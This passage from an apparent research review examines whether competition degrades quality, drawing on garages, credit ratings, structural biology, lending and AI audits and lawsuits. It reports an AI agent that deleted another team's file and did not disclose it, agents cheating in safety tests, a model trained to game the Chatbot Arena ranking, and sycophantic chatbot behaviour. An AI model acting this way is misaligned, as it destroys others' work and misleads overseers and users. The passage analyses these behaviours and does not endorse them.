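One method is to compare local markets by counting the rivals near each firm and adjusting for other differences, such as the age of the cars a garage tests. Another is to follow established firms as a new rival enters some markets faster than others. If a measure of quality falls by 5 points where the rival arrives and by 2 points where it does not, the rival's estimated effect is a fall of 3 points. This assumes that quality would otherwise have changed equally in both places. A third method is to compare projects that attract many competitors with projects that attract few, ideally with the same people working on both.

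All three can mislead if something else varies along with competition. The best safeguard is a comparison group of similar firms that have no customers to lose. For example, a garage that tests only its own company's vans has no reason to care how many other garages are nearby. If its results also vary with the number of nearby garages, something other than competition is affecting them.

### Garages and emissions tests

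In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price but can attract drivers by passing their cars. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer can be worth over $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs.

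The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the chance that a car would pass by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since about 93% of cars passed, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead for each additional rival. The first rival had about three times this effect, and later ones had less.

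The details suggest cheating. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, and the rules made this easier with cars from before the 2001 model year. Each rival raised the pass rate of those older cars by 0.25 percentage points and barely changed the rate for newer ones. Garages in their first year of testing, which had few loyal customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established garages did. Rivals had no significant effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

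Bennett and colleagues also studied a comparison group of 442 garages that tested only the vehicles of their own city government, university or utility company. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of neighbours, so it is unlikely that cars in crowded areas are simply cleaner. But the paper's coefficients imply that pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, nine times the effect at ordinary garages and in the opposite direction. A perfect comparison group would have shown no change, so places probably differ in ways that the adjustments miss.

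The same coefficients offer limited evidence of how garages would behave without rivals. Among garages with no neighbours, those that tested only their own fleet passed 4.3 percentage points fewer vehicles than those open to the public. Fleet vehicles may be used more heavily. But if even part of the gap reflects leniency, having paying customers at all matters much more than having one extra rival. The study cannot settle this because drivers can travel further than two blocks, so no public garage in it was a true monopolist.

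The closest parallel in AI is a company that tests or certifies AI systems for a fee. A developer that can choose its own tester has the same motive as a driver looking for a lenient garage. The parallel with developers is looser. Some of their customers want fewer restrictions, as Anthropic's did when they complained about refused requests, but developers can also compete on price and capability. Bennett and colleagues limit part of their conclusion to markets with restricted prices.

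### Credit ratings paid for by the companies rated

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a company will fail to repay its debts. Companies pay to be graded, and investors use the grades for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. A competitor, Fitch, then increased its share of the ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

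Fitch's market share grew much more in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in a transport category that includes airlines and trucking. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Its main sample contained 19,630 ratings of firms from 1995 to 2006.

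When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of one firm in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the difference fell to one firm in nine and was only weakly statistically significant.

The ratings also became less useful for predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch had a small share of the ratings in an industry, firms that S&P considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it considered safe. When Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that defaults in those industries were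 not inherently harder to predict.

Later work makes the rise in ratings less certain. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the data, allowing for possible other factors that drove both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and found no relation between the two. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied the credit ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

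Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a rating agency can earn an extra 3 by inflating a client's rating, at a 50% risk of losing its future business. If that business is worth 10, the average loss is 5, so the agency stays honest. If competition has reduced its value to 4, the average loss is only 2, so inflating the rating is profitable. Slow feedback makes this more tempting, since agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due.

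Software that screens borrowers or job applicants resembles credit ratings in two ways. The lender or employer pays for it, not the person being judged, and its mistakes can be slow to appear. Some take years, and others are never discovered because a rejected applicant gets no chance to prove the software wrong. Chatbots are less like credit ratings, since users can notice at least some bad answers immediately.

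### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. The quality of their work is unusually easy to measure because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records how sharply each experiment resolved the protein and how well the proposed shape fits the data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 proteins whose shapes were new to the archive.

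The researchers could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they used what was known about each protein beforehand to estimate the project's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite the result. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects had about a 10% chance of becoming races between teams, compared with 6% for the low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a random high-potential project would be worse than a random low-potential one about 69% of the time.

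Important proteins might be harder to study. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about 10%, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore examined structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less to gain from being first.

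Structural-genomics groups and teams that competed to publish did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins. As a protein's potential rose, quality fell for both, but it fell 0.4 standard deviations further for the teams competing to publish. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate of the effect of competition because the structural-genomics groups may feel some competition too. Structural-genomics groups also took longer over promising proteins, while the other teams hurried.

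Even among projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were about 0.5 standard deviations worse, so a tendency for careless scientists to choose fashionable proteins does not explain the result either. In a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed they faced strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing what the same people would have done with fewer rivals.

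Research teams in structural biology hurry to publish first even though coming second is not a disaster. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own. AI companies that expect a much larger advantage from being first might cut more corners, as the race models predict. However, unlike biologists, they have to sell their products to customers who can test them and demand a refund, which might discourage cutting corners.

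Later teams in structural biology recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment, which typically cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI company can often correct a released model more cheaply. But an inaccurate protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, while lenders using a faulty credit model turn people down for loans until somebody corrects it.

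### Mortgages priced by algorithm

Mortgage borrowers are both the lender's customers and the people harmed by unfair pricing. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) examined whether Black and Latino borrowers in the United States pay more than others with the same credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guaranteed many of the loans and charged lenders a set price for taking on the risk of default. Two borrowers in the same risk category should therefore get the same interest rate, and any difference reflects the lender's pricing decisions.

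Minority borrowers paid significantly higher rates, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. An earlier version of the paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), estimated the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home, and the total cost at $765 million. On a $300,000 loan, that gap adds about $237 in interest in the first year.

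The researchers also compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms. The earlier version reported that fintech lenders discriminated 40% less in their interest rates. In the published version, the two kinds of lender had similar gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and issued between 2009 and 2015, and on FHA refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

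Automation seems to have reduced discrimination more in loan approvals. Bartlett and colleagues estimated in 2019 that discrimination led lenders to reject 740,000 to 1.3 million applications from minority borrowers between 2009 and 2015, but they found no such discrimination by fintech lenders. Replacing loan officers with algorithms may therefore have removed bias from approvals while leaving most of it in another decision.

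Too little competition could explain the price gap that remained. Bartlett and colleagues suggested that algorithms may charge more where lenders face weaker competition, or to people who are less likely to compare offers. Adair Morse, a co-author, called this "algorithmic strategic pricing" in Mortgage Professional America's *Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds*. An algorithm could learn to do this without any information about race if, for example, people in certain neighbourhoods rarely asked a second lender for a quote. The model would then be biased because its objective, profit per loan, was poorly specified.

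This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers compared types of lender, not markets with more and fewer lenders. They also noted that discrimination was declining, perhaps because online applications had increased competition or made it easier to shop around. *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending*, a news report by Jensen, describes a study in which Shoag and Veuger reached a similar view. Veuger suggested that competition from fintech lenders had also led traditional lenders to change their practices. That would fit Becker's theory that competition gradually reduces discrimination, but the news report gives no estimate of how much competition contributed.

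Mortgage pricing is the closest of these cases to the AI market because the study examines the algorithms directly. But the findings may not apply to loans without a guarantee, where lenders, like the one that judged applicants by district, have a financial reason to keep a biased proxy that predicts default.

### Who pays and who is harmed

Competition appears to do harm when the people who pay for or reward the work want leniency or speed, and others are harmed as a result. It may help when customers are the ones wronged and can switch to another provider.

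| Setting | Who pays or rewards | What they want | Who bears the cost of poor work | Apparent effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers | A pass | People who breathe the air | More leniency |
| Corporate credit ratings | The companies rated | A high rating | Investors | Higher and less informative ratings, though the rise is disputed |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | A new result first | Scientists who use or redo the work | Faster and worse work |
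| Mortgage pricing | Borrowers | A low rate | The same borrowers | Possibly smaller gaps between groups |

There is less evidence that competition can help, but it comes from other industries as well as mortgages. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and soon learn whether their predictions were right. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors kept more goods in stock, a form of quality that customers can easily see.

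Becker and Milbourn cite a study that fits this pattern less neatly, in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market previously served by a single agency. They suspect that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, because a first rival may discipline a monopolist, while further rivals make everyone's reputation less valuable. The data from New York garages don't support this idea, because the first nearby rival increased leniency the most.

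This pattern comes from results that were already known, so it needs testing on new cases. It implies that competition among makers of hiring software will do little for rejected applicants, because employers choose the software. Competition among lenders should do more for borrowers, who can avoid a biased offer by finding a cheaper one, even if they don't know the first was biased. The prediction for chatbots is less clear, because the users who want flattery are also the people it harms.

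## Audits of AI systems on the market

Outsiders can test an AI system already on sale, often without the seller's help. They can feed it many inputs that differ in one respect, such as the name on a job application, and compare the outputs. They can also check what a company has published against a list of questions. Audits cover real products, unlike the experiments with volunteers and simulated firms. But auditors almost never have a version of the product from a market with fewer rivals, so they can only infer what competition contributed.

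### A health score based on cost

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published one of the best-known audits of a commercial algorithm. They examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra attention to people with complex illnesses. Places were limited, so the software ranked patients by need, using their predicted medical costs as a proxy.

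Cost is a poor proxy for illness when some patients have less access to care. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one sees a doctor every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. The software rates the second person as healthier. Black patients were more often in that position, so they were less likely to get a place than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

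The software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so checking its accuracy in each group would not have revealed the bias. The bias came from the objective its developers had set, which was to predict costs. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the audit also showed that predicting medical need more directly could make the selection fairer and more accurate.

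Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that the results might not apply elsewhere, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. But cost-based scores were common, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* puts the number of patients affected by such algorithms in the tens of millions.

Competition is not needed to explain why cost was used as a proxy for need. Costs are already in the billing records and need is harder to measure, so a monopolist would also have found the proxy convenient. Competition could have corrected the fault if buyers had compared products by how well they identified sick patients, but buyers who compared them by how well they predicted costs would have had no reason to switch.

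### Language models that screen job applicants

Auditors of hiring systems use a method from experiments on human employers, in which researchers send out pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 language models from eight providers. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name.

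GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. In the other 94% of pairs, the name made no difference. The field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their template had found a gap of 1.6 points among 108 large American employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

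An audit of a different decision, salary estimation, found a bias in favour of men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Male versions received higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for men on average.

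Some of that gap came from wording. The researchers had described male candidates with words such as "decisive" and female ones with words such as "empathetic", because real applications often differ in this way. They then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same description. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

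The two audits are compatible, since a model can select women for interviews more often and still predict lower pay for them. They show that an employer who checks only one decision may miss bias in another. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the task included realistic details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, twice the largest gap that Gao and colleagues found.

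Both audits tested language models directly, but employers often buy finished products, such as screening software from Workday, which is facing a class action. The makers of these products add their own instructions and scoring rules, so applicants may encounter more or less bias than the audits found.

Competition alone does not easily explain these results, because AI companies had rivals in both 2023 and 2026, yet the bias in these interview decisions changed direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies changed how they train models to behave after the initial training on text. They did not test this, and a single model from 2023 may not have been typical of its time. The audits also did not compare markets with more and fewer suppliers, so they cannot test the prediction that rivalry among makers of hiring software does little for rejected applicants.

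### What AI companies disclose

The most systematic audit of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, such as the size of its training data, the results of its risk tests and how often it enforces its rules for users. Two researchers score every item independently, and the company can then dispute the result or supply more information. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies scored 40.69 on average, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

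The fall since 2024 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, the researchers made several others stricter, and they scored some companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers had to compile six of the 13 reports from public sources, and those companies scored about half as much as the ones that wrote their own.

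Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. The table shows the five largest changes.

| Company | Main customers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | 56 | 72 |
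| OpenAI | Businesses and consumers | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | Consumers | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Businesses and consumers | 55 | 18 |

Several companies have cited competition as a reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic replied that it kept the information private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that exact figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods and help attackers. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had already cited the competitive landscape and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, used OpenAI as an example of the industry's growing secrecy.

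Audits rarely collect statements of motive, and companies have an interest in how they explain withholding information, since protecting trade secrets sounds better than avoiding lawsuits. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that published risk results could help injured customers sue. A company with no competitors would have the same legal reasons to withhold information.

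The pattern of disclosure resembles the theoretical model in which the best firm stays silent for fear of imitation. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it. Companies also published what helps sell a product. Twelve of the 13 released results on their models' capabilities, but only four released results on risks at launch.

Demanding customers may make companies more open. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored 68 on average, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and less than 23 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks and so want to know more about it. If they are right, companies competing for these customers have a reason to be open. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses,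 scored only 39. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend more on how much each company cares about transparency than on pressures common to the industry.

The Index covers what companies disclose about their models and their own conduct. None of its 100 items measures whether a person refused a loan can find out why. A company could therefore get a full score and still supply the model used in an opaque decision system.

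### Private tests for a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that journalists and the AI industry follow closely, so developers have a reason to treat a high position as a goal in itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

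"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the chatbot ranking site Chatbot Arena, found that the site had let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten in the first three months of that year. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score depends partly on which questions and voters the model happens to get. If a company submits 27 equally good versions and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by secretly submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

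Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and customers benefit when a company tests two versions and releases the better one. The paper's simulation is a less reliable guide to the size of the distortion, because the paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

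Companies can also train a model to do well in the ranking. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one stage of a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The search team that neglected accuracy to get more clicks made the same kind of trade-off. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, so they had the most opportunity to train in this way, but Singh and colleagues did not establish whether they did.

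Competition has a clearer role here than in the other audits, because a company without competitors gains nothing from a higher rank. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024. An OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Companies cannot develop a new model that quickly, so Singh and colleagues infer that they were testing several versions at once.

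The site's rules also allowed companies to hide their worse results. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would have prevented this, however fiercely the companies competed. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. This conflict of interest is a reason to treat their criticism of the organisers with caution, but it hardly affects the experiment with identical copies.

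### Users who prefer flattery

Votes and ratings can also reward answers that harm the people who like them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who received advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic model with people who received it from a non-sycophantic one. In two studies, those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

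They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The harm extends to the friend who never gets an apology, so the product can create an externality even when the customer is satisfied.

If people act on these preferences, companies can profit from flattering them. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025. Competition could strengthen the incentive, since a user annoyed by a frank answer can ask another company's system instead. But a monopolist also profits from flattery if its income grows with use.

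The studies measured people's stated intentions soon after they used the model. Over several months, some might notice that they had lost a friendship because of the advice and look for a franker adviser. Whether frankness eventually becomes a competitive advantage depends on how many users make that connection.

### Rivals of very different quality

Companies that compete for the same customers can sell products of very different quality. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the rate at which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured across 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without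 reporting the deletion.

The table gives the share of runs in which some of the agents cheated, as reported by Gray Swan and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
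| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might suggest that leading companies can be more careful than those behind them, as some race models predict. But the two Google models differ from each other almost as much as the best and worst models in the test. Market position alone cannot explain that difference, although the two models may be aimed at different customers.

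Competition therefore does not force every company down to the same level of quality. A company can survive in this market with an agent that rarely cheats, so competition alone does not explain why a rival's agent cheats in half of its runs. Competition could still have made all these models somewhat worse, or somewhat better, than they would otherwise have been. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same companies under more and less competition.

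### After a public audit

Audits can change the products they examine. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested face-analysis software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested them again after the results became public.

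All three companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software was wrong for 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, was wrong for 22.50%.

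Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, lagged behind the named companies in 2018, but there are no earlier figures for them. They may have improved as well, from a worse starting point, so the comparison doesn't show that the named companies improved more. The second test also used the same photographs as the first. Companies that knew which photographs to expect could have tuned their software to them, much as developers can train a chatbot to do well in a ranking, and the improvement on other faces may have been smaller.

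Three companies greatly reduced a serious fault within months, so much of it was avoidable with the technology of the time. They may have acted because customers could now compare them with their rivals, in which case competition helped once the information was public. But bad publicity might have led a monopolist to make the same changes.

The audits cannot show why the companies sold the earlier versions. The companies may have cut testing short to keep up with one another, or they may not have thought to check the results for darker-skinned women separately. The software would have made the same mistakes either way, so only evidence from inside a company, such as emails, test reports and testimony, can show which happened.

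## Court and company records on chatbots and social feeds

Emails and memos from the time of a decision are the best evidence of a company's motive. But lawyers and journalists tend to quote the most damaging lines, and one employee's message may not reflect what executives thought. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations that the plaintiff still has to prove. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding who was right, and companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The explanations companies publish after a failure are more credible where they embarrass the company than where they excuse it.

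Growth comes up more often than rivals in court and company records on chatbots and social feeds. A monopolist whose revenue rises with use also wants growth, so a target for daily users is not evidence of competitive pressure. Stronger evidence would be a document that gives a competitor's launch date, or the loss of users to a competitor, as the reason for a decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

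On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI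 tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, so training rewards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

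OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally had good results, as did an A/B test that compared ratings and usage between a small number of users given the new version and other users. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm that malicious users might do. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk for some time.

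Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure affected a great many people. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics were good, and it planned to let some volunteers try new versions early.

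OpenAI named no rival in either account. It described a poorly specified objective and lax oversight. The training rewarded users' immediate approval, and the A/B test measured much the same thing, so the test was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the training. A monopolist could have made the same mistake, since people tend to rate flattering advice highly whoever supplies it. Competition may have made OpenAI less willing to wait while it investigated the testers' unease, but the company did not explain what harm a delay would have done.

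### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, added employees' accounts of the same decision. OpenAI had tested several versions and chose one known internally as HH. Four employees said people who used HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

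This shows the commercial motive more clearly than OpenAI's own accounts did, because whether users return every day measures engagement as well as satisfaction. It still concerns growth rather than competition with other companies.

The Times also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message telling employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to employees who had access to the message, Turley wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

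Turley's message came six months after the April update, so it cannot explain that decision, but it is better evidence of what happened afterwards. OpenAI had made its chatbot less flattering, users seemed to like it less, and a senior manager linked the company's position to its rivals. This is the penalty for caution built into the race models. The message does not establish that OpenAI then weakened any safeguard, and a company can meet a target for daily users by improving its product.

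### The Raine lawsuit

The alleged link to competition is clearer for the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the release of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present new AI products on 14 May. As a result, according to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and Altman overruled employees who asked for more time.

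If that is true, this case meets the test for competitive pressure better than any other in this section, because it involves a specific rival, a specific date and a specific precaution that OpenAI gave up. Without Google's event, OpenAI could have released the same model later, after fuller testing.

Evidence from outside the lawsuit supports some of the allegation. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's event. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that employees felt pressured to finish the safety tests in a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A company may, however, pick a date to upstage a competitor and still complete its tests. To prove the causal claim, the Raines would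 need internal records showing when OpenAI had planned to release the model, why the date changed and which tests it dropped.

The parents would also have to connect the missing tests to their son's death. He was using ChatGPT months after the release, and OpenAI had updated the model several times by then. An amended complaint from October 2025 adds a different explanation. It alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users engaged. That would be a growth motive, which would not depend on competition from Google.

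In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The allegation about the launch date remains unproven. The case is now one of many lawsuits. Tech Justice Law, a group whose lawyers represent the Raines, has brought a dozen earlier suits against OpenAI with other firms in California's state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of those suits have been consolidated into one coordinated proceeding.

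### Facebook's ranking change

Social media companies have faced similar questions for longer, and much more of their internal correspondence is public. Their feeds are AI systems too, since models predict how each user will react to posts and rank them based on those predictions.

In January 2018 Facebook, now part of Meta, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe how the company scored posts to pursue this aim. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. The score also depended on how close the people involved were.

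Suppose a wedding photograph gets 200 likes and two long comments, which earns it 260 points. A political insult gets 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 long comments, which earns it 590. The formula counts the argument that the insult provoked as meaningful interaction.

Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that the new ranking had unhealthy effects on political content and news, and political parties in Europe told the company that the ranking pushed them towards more negative messages. By 2020 the company had removed part of the formula for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to extend that change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interactions. Facebook responded to the Journal's article by pointing out that political divisions had been growing since long before social media.

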